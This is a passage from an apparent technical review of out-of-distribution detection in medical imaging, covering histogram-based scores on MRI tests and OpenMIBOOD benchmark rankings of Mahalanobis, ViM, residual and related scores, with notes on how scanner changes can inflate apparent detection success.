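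PCA contributed little to this success. It made the covariance matrix invertible, which was otherwise impossible because the shares in a histogram's bands always add up to one. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that detection hardly depended on how much variance PCA kept, and an earlier version without PCA came second in the 2022 challenge.

On five of the seven MRI tests, the nearest-scan histogram score had an FPR95 of zero, so brightness alone was enough to detect the OOD scans. The scans of healthy brains, for instance, came from different scanners and lacked the contrast agent used in the training scans. A detector built on deep features could do very well on such a test by picking up the same cue, so its score wouldn't show that it recognises unfamiliar anatomy. A detectable shift also doesn't imply that the segmentation network will fail. Its average Dice score was 92% on familiar MRI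 scans and still 89% on those from other scanners, although the histogram score would flag every one of them as unreliable.

### Rankings on medical classification

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tests 24 scores on three medical benchmarks modelled on OpenOOD. The ID sets are crops of breast-cancer tissue (MIDOG), frames from gallbladder operations and MRI scans of healthy and Alzheimer's brains. The networks classify images instead of segmenting them. One score is the length of the PCA residual, but none is a Mahalanobis distance truncated by PCA. The table shows near-OOD AUROC in per cent.

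| Score | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 |
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 |
| Residual | 65.78 | 76.99 | 96.70 | 79.82 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 |
| kNN | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.23 | 67.73 | 71.69 | 63.88 |
| Top class probability | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 |

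The residual alone narrowly beat the Mahalanobis score on all three sets. For these networks, dropping the low-variance directions would remove most of what the best single-layer scores rely on. ReMaD comes closest to testing truncation. It gained about a point or less on near-OOD images from the same tissue set, but with different networks.

Relative Mahalanobis, one of the best scores on OpenOOD's natural images, did badly here. A likely reason is the small number of classes. With K classes, the score uses only K − 1 directions, so it had two for the three tissue classes and one for the two brain classes.

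The top class probability detected unfamiliar images little better than chance because the classifiers were often more confident on them than on familiar ones. For one kind of surgical grasper, the average probability was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from operations with robotic instruments that the network had never seen. Far-OOD images weren't reliably easier to detect than near-OOD ones. On the surgery set, the Mahalanobis score's performance fell from 76.48% on near-OOD frames to 51.47% on far-OOD frames.

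The method that clearly performs best combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer, with weights fitted to both ID and OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues caution that its lead may be misleading. It reached about 99% or more on tissue from other scanners or laboratories, but only 71.50% and 73.78% on two other tumour types imaged with the same equipment as the training set. They attribute the difference to the early layers, which respond to basic properties such as edges and colours. As with the brightness histograms, much of the method's apparent success on unfamiliar tissue comes from detecting a change of scanner.
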